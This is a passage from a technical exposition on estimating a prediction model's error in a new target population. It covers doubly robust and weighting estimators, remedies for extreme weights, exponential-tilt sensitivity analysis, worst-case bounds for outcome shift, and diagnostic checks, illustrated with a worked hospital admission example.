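Each simple estimator is right because its errors in the two groups cancel. The weight is too high by 1 for patients without a chronic illness and too low by 1.5 for those with one. Multiplied by the groups' losses and source shares, these errors contribute 0.072 and −0.072 to the weighting estimate. The predicted loss is also too high for the first group and too low for the second, which contributes 0.036 and −0.036 to the conditional-loss estimate. The doubly robust estimator's errors don't cancel, because they depend on the weight error multiplied by the true loss minus the predicted loss, which is negative in both groups. They contribute −0.072 and −0.018, for a total bias of −0.090.

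*Model misspecification and bias for inverse probability weighting and doubly robust estimators* (Waernbaum and Pazzagli, 2017) derives conditions under which a doubly robust estimator is less biased than weighting alone when both of its models are wrong. The paper's comparisons, which concern treatment effects, suggest that this happens if the outcome model is only moderately wrong. For target risk, a simple sufficient condition is that the weights are all too high or all too low, and that every predicted loss is between zero and twice the true loss. The hospital example fails the first part of this condition because some weights are too high and others too low, which is why the weighting errors could cancel.

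### Why poor overlap makes both models worse

The overlap assumption can hold even if some kinds of target patients are extremely rare in the source. Suppose chronically ill patients make up 1% of the source instead of 20%, but still 60% of the target. Their true weight is then 60, and the target risk remains 0.180.

If each sample has 1,000 patients, about 1.6% of the chronically ill patients in the pooled data belong to the source. If the membership model estimates this share at 0.8%, the fitted weight doubles to about 120 and the weighting estimate rises to 0.324. In the original example the share was 25%, and the same error of 0.8 percentage points would have raised the estimate only to 0.186. The doubly robust estimator reduces the error in the performance estimate but does not remove it. With the doubled weight and a loss model that leaves out chronic illness, its estimate is 0.269.

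The weighting estimate also varies more by chance, because the source sample now contains about ten chronically ill patients and each additional admission among them raises the estimate by 0.012. A low effective sample size (roughly, the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision) is a sign of this. In the lung cancer evaluation, trial participants with a past cancer and no high-school diploma may need a weight of about 31, so a single diagnosis among them would add about 0.002 to the weighting estimate of 0.052.

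The loss model has a different problem, which is that it has to extrapolate. Suppose the source contains patients aged 40 to 60, whose admission rate rises with age from 0.1 to 0.2, but many target patients are 80. A straight line through those rates reaches 0.3 at age 80, while a curve that doubles every 20 years reaches 0.4. The two differ by less than one percentage point between ages 40 and 60, so they are hard to tell apart using source data. If the prediction model gives 80-year-olds a probability of 0.2, their expected loss is 0.22 with the line and 0.28 with the curve.

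Poor overlap tends to make both models wrong for the same patients. These patients are rare in the source population but common in the target, so errors in their weights and predicted losses strongly affect the estimate.

### The dispute over extreme weights

Kang and Schafer were responding in part to a 2005 paper by Heejung Bang and James Robins, which recommended doubly robust estimators for routine use because they give the analyst two chances to be nearly right. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) replied in *Comment* that Kang and Schafer's simulation was not the kind of problem the recommendation was meant for. Robins and a co-author had warned in 2000 that outcome regression might be preferable when weights vary greatly.

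They repeated the simulation and found that each of the largest errors came from one person. In one sample, a person's true weight was 38.7 but the fitted weight was 17,068. Because the estimate averages over 1,000 people, this weight multiplied that person's prediction error by about 17, and the doubly robust estimate was −2,213. Removing this sample and one other reduced the variance of the estimates from 6,854 to 890.

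Robins and colleagues also suggested that luck or "cherry-picking" explained the success of outcome regression. To test whether that success was general, they kept the same population but swapped the recorded and missing outcomes. The table gives root-mean-square errors, calculated from the mean squared errors they reported, for samples of 1,000 with both models wrong. Normalised weights are rescaled to average 1. Robins and colleagues recommended considering the last two estimators when weights vary greatly.

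| Estimator | Original data | Recorded and missing outcomes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Weighting, not normalised | 203.6 | 2.5 |
| Weighting, normalised | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Doubly robust | 83.9 | 3.4 |
| Doubly robust, normalised correction | 13.9 | 3.4 |
| Doubly robust, weighted regression | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Doubly robust, adjusted weights | 3.8 | 3.3 |

Outcome regression performed best in the first case and worst in the second, while unnormalised weighting did the opposite. The weighted-regression and adjusted-weight forms were never the best, but they did reasonably well in both cases.

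In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) denied choosing a favourable example. They had fixed its main features in advance to resemble a study of dieting and body mass among adolescents, and had expected it to show the benefits of using two models. They also disputed the explanation that their linear regression was nearly correct. Its predictions were too low in the middle of the range and too high at the extremes, but these errors largely cancelled among people with missing outcomes.

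In the swapped data the errors did not cancel, but Kang and Schafer argued that an analyst could have noticed the problem, because a plot of the regression's residuals against the fitted probability of a recorded outcome showed a clear curve. When they added terms for this curve to the regression, its root-mean-square error fell from 5.2 to 2.8, below that of every doubly robust estimator in the table.

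The two sides therefore disagreed about whether data can reveal which estimator to trust. Robins and colleagues thought the data usually cannot when the weights are highly variable, because too few people provide the relevant information. They advised either making no estimate or reporting how it changes across many weight and outcome models. Their pessimism seems more appropriate for target risk. The covariates in Kang and Schafer's example explained 81% of the variance in recorded outcomes, which makes a pattern in the errors easy to see. In the original hospital source, chronic illness explains only 7% of the variance in squared-error losses, because most of that variance comes from whether each patient happens to be admitted.

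There was more agreement about when doubly robust estimators work. Kang and Schafer cite an earlier comparison in which no fitted probability was below 0.07 and a doubly robust method did slightly better than one based only on an outcome model. In their rejoinder, they called the search for a foolproof method "quixotic and futile".

### Normalising and trimming the weights

The true density ratio averages 1 over the source. Normalising divides the fitted weights by their average so that they also average 1. In the hospital example with weights of 1.5, this changes every weight to 1 and raises the doubly robust estimate from 0.090 to 0.120. The remaining error comes from the relative weights of the two groups, which normalising doesn't change. Normalising also lowers the weighting estimate from 0.180 to 0.120. The original estimate was correct only because two errors cancelled.

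A normalised weighting estimate is a weighted average of observed losses, so it cannot exceed the largest one. Without normalisation, a patient with a weight of 17,068 and a classification error of 1 would give an estimated error rate above 17 in a sample of 1,000, although the highest possible rate is 1. But normalising leaves this patient with most of the total weight, so the estimate is close to one person's loss. Normalising the correction in a doubly robust estimate gives weaker protection, because the result can still be anywhere from −1 to 2 when losses and predicted losses are between 0 and 1.

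Analysts also limit extreme weights directly. In Testa and colleagues' simulation with a wrong weight model, limiting the fitted probabilities reduced the error of weighting from 11.1 to 1.9. When the weight model was right, the same limits changed the bias only from −0.02 to −0.14.

Limiting the weights can bias the estimate much more when the heavily weighted patients differ from the rest. In the hospital example with 1% chronic illness in the source and 60% in the target, limiting weights to 10 and then normalising them gives a weighting estimate of 0.120. This is the risk in a population where 20% of patients are chronically ill.

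Trimming can also mean removing patients with extreme weights. If the analyst removes all chronically ill patients from both samples, the estimate is 0.090. This is correct for the other 40% of the target, but not for the whole population in which the hospital will use the model. In the lung cancer evaluation, trimming would tend to remove people with little schooling or a past cancer, whom the trial under-represented. Kang and Schafer advise against removing such people, because these people provide the best information about similar people whose outcomes are missing.

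Another option is to make the weight model less sensitive to outliers. Kang and Schafer nearly halved the error of weighting in samples of 1,000 by replacing the logistic regression with a more robust version, but the error was still more than three times that of outcome regression.

### Bounded estimators

Robins and colleagues recommend doubly robust estimators that cannot give impossible values, and describe two ways to build them. One is to fit the loss model to the source by weighted regression with an intercept, which makes the weighted differences between observed and predicted losses sum to zero. The correction is then zero, so the estimate is the average predicted loss in the target. If the form of the model keeps predictions between 0 and 1, the estimate also stays between 0 and 1.

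The other way is to adjust the weights until the average predicted loss is the same in the weighted source as in the target. The doubly robust estimate then equals a weighted average of observed losses. In the hospital example with weights of 1.5 and predicted losses of 0.18, both methods give 0.120, so they avoid the worst result but do not recover the target risk.

These estimators give up exact unbiasedness. Robins and colleagues point out that, even with known weights, no exactly unbiased estimator of a proportion is guaranteed to stay within the range of the observed outcomes. When weights vary greatly, they consider staying within that range more important than exact unbiasedness, because scientists would not publish an impossible proportion such as 17.

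In weighted regression, a few heavily weighted patients can also pull the fitted line almost exactly through their own outcomes. If those outcomes are mostly due to chance, as admissions are, the line may extrapolate badly to other target patients. The adjusted-weight form avoids extrapolation but can still depend on a few patients. Robins and colleagues therefore do not recommend either form in general.

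Some doubly robust regressions extrapolate even further. One adds the fitted inverse probability to the outcome regression as an extra covariate. In a typical simulated sample, the largest value of this covariate was 80 among people with recorded outcomes and 1,800 among the others. With both models wrong and samples of 1,000 people, Kang and Schafer found that this method had a root-mean-square error of about 230,000. For a yes-or-no outcome, a logistic form would keep the estimate between 0 and 1.

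### Clipping the correction

Testa and colleagues propose limiting the final estimate by comparing it with the two simple ones. The doubly robust estimate can be written as

R̂_DR = R̂_CL + R̂_W − (1/n_P) Σ ŵ(X_i)ĥ(X_i).

Their method, adaptive correction clipping, limits the last term so that the final estimate stays between the smaller simple estimate minus a margin δ and the larger one plus δ. Its error is therefore at most δ greater than the larger of the two simple estimators' errors, in every sample and however wrong the fitted models are.

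In their simulation with both models wrong and 1,000 people, clipping reduced the root-mean-square error from 77.6 to 2.2 and raised coverage from 72% to 97%. Clipping made little difference when at least one model was right. The 97% coverage is less impressive than it appears, because the clipped estimator's intervals were as wide as the doubly robust estimator's, averaging 43.5. Outcome regression's intervals had an average width of 4.6, but only 82% contained the true mean.

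The guarantee depends on the margin. Testa and colleagues suggest σ log(n)/n^(1/4), where σ measures the scale of the outcome. It shrinks slowly enough that, when both models are right and converge fast enough, clipping eventually stops affecting the estimate and ordinary confidence intervals remain valid. But if σ is the standard deviation of the losses, which is 0.23 in the original hospital source, the margin for 1,000 patients is about 0.28. The estimate of 0.090 is only 0.09 below the two simple estimates, so clipping would leave it unchanged. The margin would fall below 0.09 only with more than a million patients.

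The simulation's outcomes have a standard deviation of 36, which would give a margin of about 45. Clipping with that margin would have left most of the doubly robust estimates unchanged, since their median error was only 5.3. Yet clipping reduced the median error to 1.7, so the simulation must have used a smaller scale.

A margin of zero keeps the estimate between the two simple ones. It would correct the hospital estimate to 0.180, and it reduced the simulation's error to 1.7. However, the estimate's distribution is then no longer approximately normal, even when both models are right, so its confidence interval requires a special bootstrap.

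Clipping with no margin can also move a correct estimate away from the truth. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.5 for patients without a chronic illness and 2 for those with one, and the predicted losses are 0.06 and 0.24 respectively. The weight is right for the first group and the predicted loss is right for the second, so the doubly robust estimate is correct, at 0.180. The weighting estimate is 0.132 and the conditional-loss estimate is 0.168, so clipping to the range between them lowers the doubly robust estimate to 0.168.

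Testa and colleagues also applied their method to 270 protein fragments in brain samples from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. They found significant differences for 55 fragments with the doubly robust estimator and 67 with the clipped version. They did not correct for testing so many fragments, and the true differences are unknown, so the higher count is weak evidence that clipping improved accuracy.

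Another form of clipping has a similar trade-off. In simulations with contaminated data, *Cross-Fitted Doubly Robust Estimation with Student-t Outcome Engines* (2026) found that clipping the correction reduced root-mean-square error by 26% to 45%. But the usual standard error left out the uncertainty in choosing the clipping limit, so with 20% contamination it was 12% too small and coverage fell to 92%.

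### Outcome shift after these remedies

None of these remedies addresses outcome shift, because they all rely on the covariate-shift assumption. If chronically ill patients again have an admission rate of 0.6 in the target, the target risk is 0.204. Clipping raises the hospital estimate from 0.090 to 0.180. This removes the error caused by the two wrong models, but the estimate is still 0.024 too low.

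Removing a group makes outcome shift within it irrelevant to the estimate. Without the chronically ill patients, the estimate of 0.090 is correct for the remaining patients, whatever the admission rate among the chronically ill. But it doesn't measure the model's performance on the chronically ill, who make up 60% of the target and whose admissions are hardest to predict.

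## Sensitivity analysis for a change in the outcome mechanism

An analyst who suspects outcome shift but has no target outcomes can still do a sensitivity analysis, which means calculating the target risk under a range of assumed shifts. If a hospital would accept any Brier score below 0.25, and every plausible shift gives a score below that, the hospital can use the model without knowing which shift occurred. The conclusion depends on which shifts the analyst considers plausible and how they describe them.

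### The exponential tilt

In their sensitivity analysis, Steingrimsson and colleagues describe the shift with one number, η (eta). They assume that the probability of outcome y in the target is

Q(y | x) = e^(ηy) P(y | x) / E_P[e^(ηY) | x],

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is an exponential tilt. For a yes-or-no outcome, it multiplies the odds of the event by e^η at every x. Covariate shift corresponds to η = 0. With η = 0.69 the odds double, so the hospital model's two groups would have admission rates of 0.18 and 0.57 in the target instead of 0.1 and 0.4.

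Statisticians had already used the tilt to account for patients who drop out of trials. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) adapted it to extend trial results to people outside the trial. That method uses a separate η for each treatment, but estimating a prediction model's error requires only one.

By the link between selection and outcome shift described earlier, the odds of belonging to the target are then e^η times as high for people who have the event as for people with the same covariates who don't. Label shift is a special case because it also multiplies the odds of the event by the same factor at every x. In the earlier example where 30% of target patients were chronically ill, a tilt with a multiplier of about 4.1 gives the label-shift estimate of 0.275.

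For continuous outcomes, the analyst can replace y in the exponent with any increasing function of y. If the analyst keeps y and outcomes are normally distributed at each x, the tilt shifts their mean but not their variance, so it would not capture a target population whose outcomes are more variable.

Once η is fixed, the source outcomes and target covariates determine the target risk. Write L₁ and L₀ for the loss at x if the event does or does not happen. The tilted conditional loss is

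h_η(x) = [e^η r_P(x) L₁ + (1 − r_P(x)) L₀] / c_η(x), with c_η(x) = e^η r_P(x) + 1 − r_P(x),

and the target risk is E_Q[h_η(X)]. The simplest estimator fits the outcome rate r_P in the source, calculates ĥ_η for every target case and averages the results. Steingrimsson and colleagues also give a version with a correction:

R̂(η) = (1/n_Q) Σ ĥ_η(X_j) + (1/n_P) Σ ŵ(X_i) [e^(ηY_i)/ĉ_η(X_i)] (L_i − ĥ_η(X_i)),

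which at η = 0 is the doubly robust estimator. The analyst repeats the calculation for many values of η and plots the estimates.

Sometimes the source patients are part of the target population, as when a study recruits some members of a registry. Their losses are observed, so the analyst applies the tilt only to the other members. If 40% of the registry joined the study, η affects the average loss only through the 60% who did not.

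### Choosing η from the target's outcome rate

The data contain no information about η, but outside sources may report how common the outcome is in the target. Steingrimsson and colleagues use such a rate, μ, to choose η. They solve

(1/n_Q) Σ e^η r̂_P(X_j) / [e^η r̂_P(X_j) + 1 − r̂_P(X_j)] = μ.

The left side is the overall outcome rate that the tilt implies for the target. It increases with η, so the equation has only one solution. In the lung cancer evaluation, for example, an estimate of six-year lung cancer incidence among eligible smokers would determine η without anyone following up the NHANES respondents. If people who never have a CT scan receive fewer diagnoses, η would be negative.

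In the hospital example, admission rates of 0.1 and 0.4 imply an overall rate of 0.28 in the target. If the hospital knows from its annual statistics that the rate is 0.40, the odds multiplier has to be about 1.85 (η = 0.62). The ratio of the overall odds is only 1.71, so using it as the multiplier would give a rate below the known one.

When the rate is uncertain, the analyst can try a range of rates and convert each one into a value of η. Steingrimsson and colleagues did this with data from the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which included a trial of surgery against medical treatment for stable coronary artery disease and also followed eligible patients who declined to join. The source was the 430 patients who had surgery outside the trial, and the target was the trial participants who had surgery.

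The researchers fitted a logistic regression for death within ten years on half of the source patients and evaluated it on the other half. The two populations were similar in age, but 74% of the source patients had disease in a proximal coronary vessel, compared with 61% of the target patients. The death rate outside the trial was 0.186. The researchers considered target death rates from half to twice that rate, 0.093 to 0.372, which correspond to η from −0.95 to 1.25. Across this range, the estimated Brier score varied from 0.11 to 0.27. Replacing the logistic regressions for the nuisance functions with generalised additive models gave similar results.

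Most of this range comes from the assumed death rate rather than the particular model. A model that predicted a risk of 0.186 for everyone would have a Brier score of 0.09 at the lowest assumed rate and 0.27 at the highest. The researchers did not compare the range with the trial participants' actual deaths, so the analysis illustrates the method but doesn't test it. In the journal version, Steingrimsson and colleagues apply the method to lung cancer screening instead.

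Halving and doubling the source rate is also a poor rule when the covariates differ greatly between source and target. The source hospital's overall admission rate is 0.16, so the rule covers target rates from 0.08 to 0.32, which give risk estimates from 0.121 to 0.193. If the chronically ill have an admission rate of 0.6 in the target, the overall rate is 0.40 and the true risk is 0.204, both outside these ranges. A range centred on 0.28, the rate expected from the target's covariates, would have included both.

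### A tilt of the wrong form

A tilt matched to the exact outcome rate in the target can still give the wrong risk. Suppose the true shift multiplies the odds of admission by 2.25 for the chronically ill and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The matched tilt multiplies both groups' odds by 1.85, which gives admission rates of 0.171 and 0.553 and an estimated target risk of 0.221. The true risk is 0.204, so the error is 0.017, compared with −0.024 without a tilt.

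The tilt overestimates the risk because it assigns some of the extra admissions to patients without a chronic illness. Each extra admission in that group adds 0.8 to the loss, because the model predicted only 0.1, while each one among the chronically ill adds 0.2.

| Target admission rates, x = 0 and x = 1 | Overall rate | Matched odds multiplier | True risk | Estimate without tilt | Estimate with tilt |
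|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.85 | 0.204 | 0.180 | 0.221 |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.138 | 0.180 | 0.119 |
| 0.025 and 0.6 | 0.37 | 1.60 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.210 |

The tilt reduces the error in the first two rows but creates one in the third, where the original estimate happened to be right.

*SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization* (2025) notes that η can depend on the covariates. An analyst who has reason to think that only chronically ill patients differ could tilt only their odds. Matching the overall rate of 0.40 would then give exactly 0.204, whereas tilting only the other patients' odds to match it would give 0.276. The overall rate cannot determine which version is right, because it gives one equation for two unknown multipliers.

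Without any assumption about where the extra admissions occur, the target risk could be anywhere from 0.180 to 0.420 when the overall rate is 0.40. This range is still wide, though narrower than the range of 0.100 to 0.540 that applies when the rate is unknown. The tilt narrows it to a single number only by assuming that the odds changed equally for everyone.

Data from several source studies can provide some evidence about the assumption of a constant odds multiplier. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) gives each source study its own tilt parameter when estimating what share of people with a condition a model would detect in the target. If every study differs from the target by a constant odds multiplier, the studies must also differ from one another by constant multipliers, which can be checked against their recorded outcomes. If the odds ratio between two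 source hospitals varies with chronic illness, a constant multiplier cannot be right for both. If the ratio is constant, that is only weak evidence that a third hospital also differs from them by a constant multiplier.

### The loss of double robustness

Introducing a tilt makes the estimate more dependent on the outcome model. By the same steps as before, the estimator with the correction misses the tilted target risk by

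E_P[(ŵ(X) c_η(X)/ĉ_η(X) − w(X)) (h_η(X) − ĥ_η(X))].

If the outcome model is right, the second factor is zero and the weights do not matter. Steingrimsson and colleagues prove that the estimator then approaches the right value whether or not the model for population membership is right. If the weights are right but the outcome model is wrong, neither factor is generally zero, because ĉ_η also comes from the outcome model. The estimator is therefore no longer doubly robust for a yes-or-no outcome.

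In the hospital example, an outcome model that leaves out chronic illness predicts an admission rate of 0.16 for everyone. Without a tilt, the right weights correct this error and the estimate is 0.180. With an odds multiplier of 1.85, ĉ_η is 1.14 for everyone, although the true values are 1.09 and 1.34. The estimate then approaches 0.229 instead of 0.221.

A wrong outcome model can do more damage by leading the analyst to choose the wrong η. If the model gives everyone a rate of 0.16, the analyst needs a multiplier of 3.5 to reach the known rate of 0.40. Part of that difference arises because the target has more chronically ill patients, but the analyst attributes all of it to outcome shift. Even with the right weights, the estimate approaches 0.293, which is further from the true risk of 0.204 than the estimate without the tilt.

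The estimator with the correction still tolerates slowly converging fits, because its bias depends on products of fitting errors.

Steingrimsson and colleagues restore double robustness by modelling selection directly:

log odds(target | x, y) = a(x) + ηy.

The weight for each source patient then comes from a(x) and the patient's own outcome, without an outcome model. The analyst chooses the coefficients of a(x) so that the source patients' weights add up to the size of the target sample, because an ordinary logistic regression cannot estimate a(x) when y is missing for everyone in the target. If a(x) has several coefficients, the analyst needs further conditions, such as equal covariate averages in the weighted source and the target.

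With 1,000 patients in each hospital sample, the source contains 80 chronically ill patients who are admitted and 120 who are not. These 200 patients must represent 600 target patients, and an admitted patient must count 1.85 times as much as one who is not. The weights are therefore about 4.15 for admitted patients and 2.24 for the others. The same calculation gives 0.85 and 0.46 for patients without a chronic illness. These weights give an estimate of 0.221 even if the outcome model predicts 0.16 for everyone.

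The hospital example needs only one value of a(x) for each group. With many covariates, the analyst has to choose a parametric form, such as a linear one, and the method does not work with machine-learning fits. For the assumed η, the estimate approaches the right value if either a(x) or the tilted loss model is right. This double robustness does not help if the odds did not change equally for everyone.

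### Worst-case bounds

Another approach is to limit how large the shift can be at each x but let it vary freely within that limit. The analyst then reports the lowest and highest target risk that the limit allows. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) derives such bounds for survival models. It assumes that the log-odds of survival differ between source and target by at most γ among patients with the same predictions. With γ = 0.2, the odds in the target can range from 0.82 to 1.22 times those in the source.

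The expected Brier loss rises with the outcome rate at predictions below 0.5 and falls with it above 0.5, so the highest and lowest losses at each x occur at the ends of the range of rates that the limit allows. Averaging each patient's highest loss over the target gives the upper bound, and averaging the lowest gives the lower bound. The bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is possible under the assumption.

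Both of the hospital model's predictions are below 0.5, so the worst case is an upward shift in both groups. The bounds therefore equal the estimates from the largest upward and downward tilts. A tilt with a multiplier of 1.38 raises the Brier score to 0.20. If the hospital requires a score below 0.20, the model meets that requirement under any shift that changes each group's odds by a factor of less than 1.38, even if the two groups change differently.

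A common tilt can make the estimate look much less sensitive than it is when predictions lie on both sides of 0.5. Suppose the model predicted 0.6 for chronically ill patients instead of 0.4. The covariate-shift estimate would be 0.204. As the odds multiplier varied from 1/2.25 to 2.25, the tilted estimate would stay between 0.204 and 0.212, because higher admission rates increase the loss in one group and reduce it in the other. If the groups can shift in opposite directions, the same limit on the multiplier allows any risk from 0.163 to 0.257.

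The scale on which the analyst limits the shift also matters. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of a treatment outside a trial. It limits the probability of each outcome in the target, divided by its probability in the trial, to between 1/Λ and Λ. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which concerns language models that stand in for consumers, instead limits the difference between average outcomes at each x.

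The table applies all three kinds of limit to the hospital model with its original predictions. Each limit is just large enough to include the true shift, in which the admission rate of chronically ill patients rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Limit on the shift in each group | Possible rate, x = 0 | Possible rate, x = 1 | Possible target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds change by a factor of at most 2.25 | 0.047–0.200 | 0.229–0.600 | 0.142–0.236 |
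| Probability of each outcome changes by a factor of at most 1.5 | 0.067–0.150 | 0.267–0.600 | 0.153–0.220 |
| Admission rate changes by at most 0.2 | 0–0.300 | 0.200–0.600 | 0.124–0.268 |

The widths differ mostly because of patients without a chronic illness. An increase of 0.2 would triple their admission rate, while a factor of 1.5 would raise it by 0.05. Knowing the overall outcome rate can narrow the bounds further. If that rate is 0.40 and the odds change by a factor of at most 2.25, the target risk must be between 0.204 and 0.228.

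Choosing the limit is as difficult as choosing η. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* suggests using the size of the covariate shift as a plausible maximum, because Jin and colleagues (2025) found that outcome shifts were typically no larger than covariate shifts. But this is only a pattern in past data, and two hospitals with identical covariates can still provide different care. Asiaee and colleagues avoid choosing one limit by reporting the smallest Λ at which the possible treatment effects include zero. Readers can then judge whether a shift of that size is plausible.

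### Comparing two models

A hospital may only need to know which of two models is better. Choi and colleagues point out that both models are evaluated against the same unknown outcomes, so the analyst should bound the difference between their risks directly. Subtracting separately calculated bounds can combine a high admission rate for one model with a low rate for the other, and the two rates cannot both be true.

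For instance, the hospital could compare its model with a rule that predicts 0.16 for everyone. Under covariate shift, the model's Brier score is 0.036 lower than the rule's. If each group's odds can change by a factor of at most 1.5, bounding the difference directly puts the model's advantage between 0.007 and 0.066, so the model is better under every allowed shift. Bounding the two scores separately and then subtracting gives a wider range, from an advantage of 0.109 to a disadvantage of 0.036.

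Choi and colleagues tested the method on two breast cancer comparisons and one of Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer. In each comparison, they withheld the target outcomes, calculated the bounds and checked them against the outcomes. They did this for four ways of dividing the source data, giving 12 cases. The separate intervals were 1.8 to 16 times as wide as the direct ones. The difference was greatest for Wilms tumour, where both models' predictions were on the same side of 0.5 for at least 96% of patients.

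The check also shows how misleading the estimate without outcome shift can be. When the researchers moved from Dutch to German breast cancer patients, that estimate put the new model's advantage at 0.018 to 0.026, depending on how they divided the data. The estimate from the later outcomes was only 0.009 to 0.011. With γ = 0.3, the direct interval contained the later estimate in 10 of the 12 cases. In one Wilms tumour case, even the interval with γ = 0.5 did not contain the later estimate. The actual shift may have been larger, but the outcome model could also have been wrong, and the later estimate had its own chance error.

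These intervals leave out sampling error, so Choi and colleagues add a bootstrap margin and recommend a model only if the whole widened interval favours it. With γ = 0.2, across 100 divisions of each source dataset, direct bounds supported the new model in 30, 11 and 8 of them, and separate bounds in 1, 0 and 0. The later estimates never contradicted a recommendation, but they favoured the new model every time, so they could not show how often the method would recommend a worse one.

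In simulations where the old model was better, the direct method recommended the wrong model at most once in 1,000 runs. But the intervals' coverage was often below the intended 95%. Coverage was between 81% and 86% when 70% of source patients had incomplete follow-up, even though the fitted models had the right form.

Choi and colleagues also compare patients with the same pair of predictions, who may still have different covariates. The mix of covariates among these patients can differ between hospitals, which changes the outcome rate at that pair of predictions even if covariate shift holds. Their γ has to allow for this as well as for any real outcome shift.

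### Sensitivity functions for prediction sets

Yang and colleagues extend the tilt to prediction sets. A prediction set is a range of outcomes that should contain a new patient's outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. If the outcome mechanism differs in the target, the sets can contain the outcome less often than stated.

They replace η with a sensitivity function γ(x, y), which the analyst specifies in advance. It is the log of the odds ratio between source and target (source over target) for outcome y against a baseline outcome. The exponential tilt is the special case γ(x, y) = −ηy. A sensitivity function can also represent the true shift in the hospital example, where γ is −0.81 for admission among the chronically ill and zero everywhere else.

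For any given γ, Yang and colleagues derive a doubly robust equation for the size of the prediction sets. The equation holds if the analyst correctly models either the odds of population membership at the baseline outcome or how far outcomes fall from their predictions in the target. As in the second form of the exponential tilt, these models are hard to fit because target outcomes are missing. Yang and colleagues leave that problem open, so their result is not yet a complete procedure.

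They contrast their method with a 2021 proposal by Jin and colleagues, which limits how much the distribution of an unmeasured covariate can differ between the two groups. This limit is hard to interpret because the same value can describe a small difference across many values of the covariate or a large difference across a few. A function of the outcome itself is more direct, but the analyst has to specify it for every x and y, and few analysts know enough about the target to do that with confidence.

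### Learning the size of the error from earlier populations

Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues widen confidence intervals using the errors of past estimates, which can replace a guess about the shift. For each earlier population k, let d_k be the estimate made without that population's outcomes minus the estimate made with them. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues assume that the underlying biases are normally distributed with mean ρ and variance τ². They estimate ρ by the average of the d_k values. To estimate τ², they take the variance of the d_k values, subtract the part expected from sampling error, and set any negative result to zero.

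Applied to target risk, the new 95% interval is

R̂ − ρ̂ ± 1.96 √(SE² + τ̂²),

where SE is the usual standard error. Suppose that in earlier hospitals the estimates were too low by 0.010 on average, and that the bias had a standard deviation of 0.020 between hospitals. With an estimate of 0.180 and a standard error of 0.0058, the usual interval runs from 0.169 to 0.191 and misses the true risk of 0.204. The new one is centred on 0.190 and runs from 0.149 to 0.231.

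The method requires only the earlier estimates and their standard errors, so hospitals do not have to share patient records. It also accounts for bias from misspecified nuisance models if the analyst used the same procedure in the earlier hospitals, whereas a tilt or worst-case bound addresses only outcome shift.

ρ̂ and τ̂ are unreliable when they are estimated from few earlier populations. In simulations by Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues, the widened intervals sometimes had low coverage with four earlier populations, particularly when the original estimates were badly biased. Resampling the earlier populations to account for the uncertainty in ρ̂ and τ̂ reduced this problem, as did using 24 populations instead of four.

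They also tested the method on a collection of experiments in which a model predicted each treatment's long-term effect. Widening the intervals raised from 68% to 100% the share that overlapped with the intervals based on actual outcomes. The widened intervals were on average 2.9 times as wide as those based on actual outcomes, up from 1.2 times before widening. Overlap is an easier test than coverage, since two intervals can overlap when only one contains the true value.

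The coverage guarantee holds on average over populations whose biases follow the same distribution as before, so it does not apply to a target population chosen because it is unusual.

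## Checks that need no target outcomes

An analyst can use the source data and the target covariates to detect wrong weights, poor overlap and a wrong loss model. Detecting outcome shift requires information from outside these data, such as a published outcome rate or other populations with known outcomes.

### Balance and the size of the weights

Weights equal to the density ratio give every covariate the same distribution in the weighted source as in the target. Analysts usually check this with the standardised difference, which is the difference between a covariate's averages in the weighted source and the target, divided by its standard deviation. Chronically ill patients make up 20% of the source and 60% of the target, so the standardised difference is 0.89 when every weight is 1. Giving them a weight of 3 and other patients a weight of 0.5 raises their share of the weighted source to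 60% and reduces the standardised difference to zero.

*Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2023) accepts a set of weights only if no standardised difference exceeds 0.1. In the hospital example, the share of chronically ill patients could be wrong by about 5 percentage points and still pass this check, which would move the weighting estimate by about 0.007.

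If a covariate's average differs between the weighted source and the target by more than chance would explain, the weights are wrong. They can also be wrong when the averages match. Suppose 30% of patients in each population live alone. In the source, living alone is unrelated to chronic illness, but in the target everyone who lives alone is chronically ill. Weights of 3 for chronically ill patients and 0.5 for the others balance both covariates, yet patients with both characteristics make up 18% of the weighted source and 30% of the target. If the model predicts especially badly for these patients, the estimated error is too low. The averages of products and squares of covariates are therefore worth comparing too.

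Dahabreh and colleagues recommend checking that the fitted weights average about 1 over the source. In their analysis of the coronary surgery trial, the average was 1.001 and the covariates were well balanced after weighting. The earlier example in which every weight was 1.5 fails this check, but weights that all equal 1 pass it.

Large weights are a warning that the estimate depends on few people. The effective sample size summarises this dependence:

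n_eff = (Σ ŵ(X_i))² / Σ ŵ(X_i)²,

where both sums run over source cases. With 1,000 source patients, 800 have a weight of 0.5 and 200 have a weight of 3. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 500, half the source sample. If only 1% of source patients are chronically ill, ten patients carry 60% of the total weight and the effective sample size is 28.

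*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces this formula to a 1992 technical report and criticises it. The effective sample size is meant to be the number of cases drawn directly from the target that would give an equally precise estimate. That number depends on what the analyst is averaging, but the formula uses only the weights. In the hospital example, with the true density ratio and normalised weights, the source sample estimates the Brier score as precisely as 927 target patients would. For the error rate of a model that never predicts admission, the equivalent number is 418, but the formula gives 500 for both.

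The effective sample size reaches its maximum of 1,000 when every weight equals 1, so a high value is not evidence that the weights are right. It can also be high when overlap fails completely. If the source contains no chronically ill patients, every source patient has a weight of 0.4 and the effective sample size is again 1,000. The average weight of 0.4 shows that 60% of the target has no counterpart in the source. Normalising the weights would hide this, so the analyst should check the average first.

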